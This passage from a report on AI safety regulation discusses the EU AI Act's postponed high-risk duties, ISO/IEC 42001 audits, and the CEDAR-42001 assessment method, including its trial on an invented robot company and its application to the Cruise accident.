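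The European Union's AI Act will impose duties before deployment. Its high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI in many products that EU safety law already covers. Providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness.

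The Act also requires a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system to obtain a new conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. Systems that keep learning are exempt only for changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start. Routine retraining, which the National Academies consider necessary wherever a system will encounter new kinds of objects, can therefore require a new assessment, so a provider has to decide in advance which changes it expects to make.

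These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act gives no figures for delay, takeover time or recoverable states, so technical standards or manufacturers will have to supply them.

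### Whether reviews prevent failures

A company can pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without having answered the technical questions. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its risk assessments, responsibilities and corrective actions. Passing the audit does not certify that a robot is safe or show which layer a weakness belongs to.

Surve and colleagues designed CEDAR-42001 to add that information, dividing the standard into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor examines the evidence, and fixed rules determine whether the organisation conforms. The assessor also assigns the finding to one of seven layers, from the physical process up to human supervision, or to the organisation's governance. Five scores from 0 to 4 describe how well the organisation documents the practice, carries it out, monitors it, improves it and coordinates it across layers.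 A program compares the result with a target that rises with the possible harm, and recommends an action.

Surve and colleagues tried the method on an invented company that operates mobile robots. The company conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those 143 (34%) reached the highest of three bands for monitoring, improvement and coordination across layers. With other reasonable thresholds, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Coordination across layers had the lowest average score, 1.65 out of 4. Surve and colleagues wrote the company's records themselves, so these figures are not evidence about real companies. They show that an organisation can meet most of the standard while its monitoring is weak.

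Only 32 of the 159 questions concerned the seven technical layers, and the other 127 concerned governance. An audit of this kind can show that a company needs to test its controller, but it does not replace the test.

Surve and colleagues found enough evidence in public records to assess 51 questions for the Cruise accident, and 50 of the findings were failures. The injury happened in the physical layer, but the weaknesses were mainly in perception, decision-making, human supervision and governance. One recommended action is to validate the control logic and have the car stay still after a collision. The assessment is less impressive because it drew on investigators' reports that had already identified these problems.

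Surve and colleagues write that their results do not show the method leads to better decisions or prevents accidents. Different assessors might also give different scores. Accident inquiries offer some indirect support for asking such questions early. For example, testing Ariane's inertial software with the real trajectory before launch would have exposed the fault. But inquiries start from a known failure, while a reviewer beforehand has to choose among thousands of possible tests. Comparing failure rates in similar plants with and without such reviews would provide better evidence. Surve and colleagues propose a smaller step, in which several assessors examine real organisations and compare their findings with independent technical tests.
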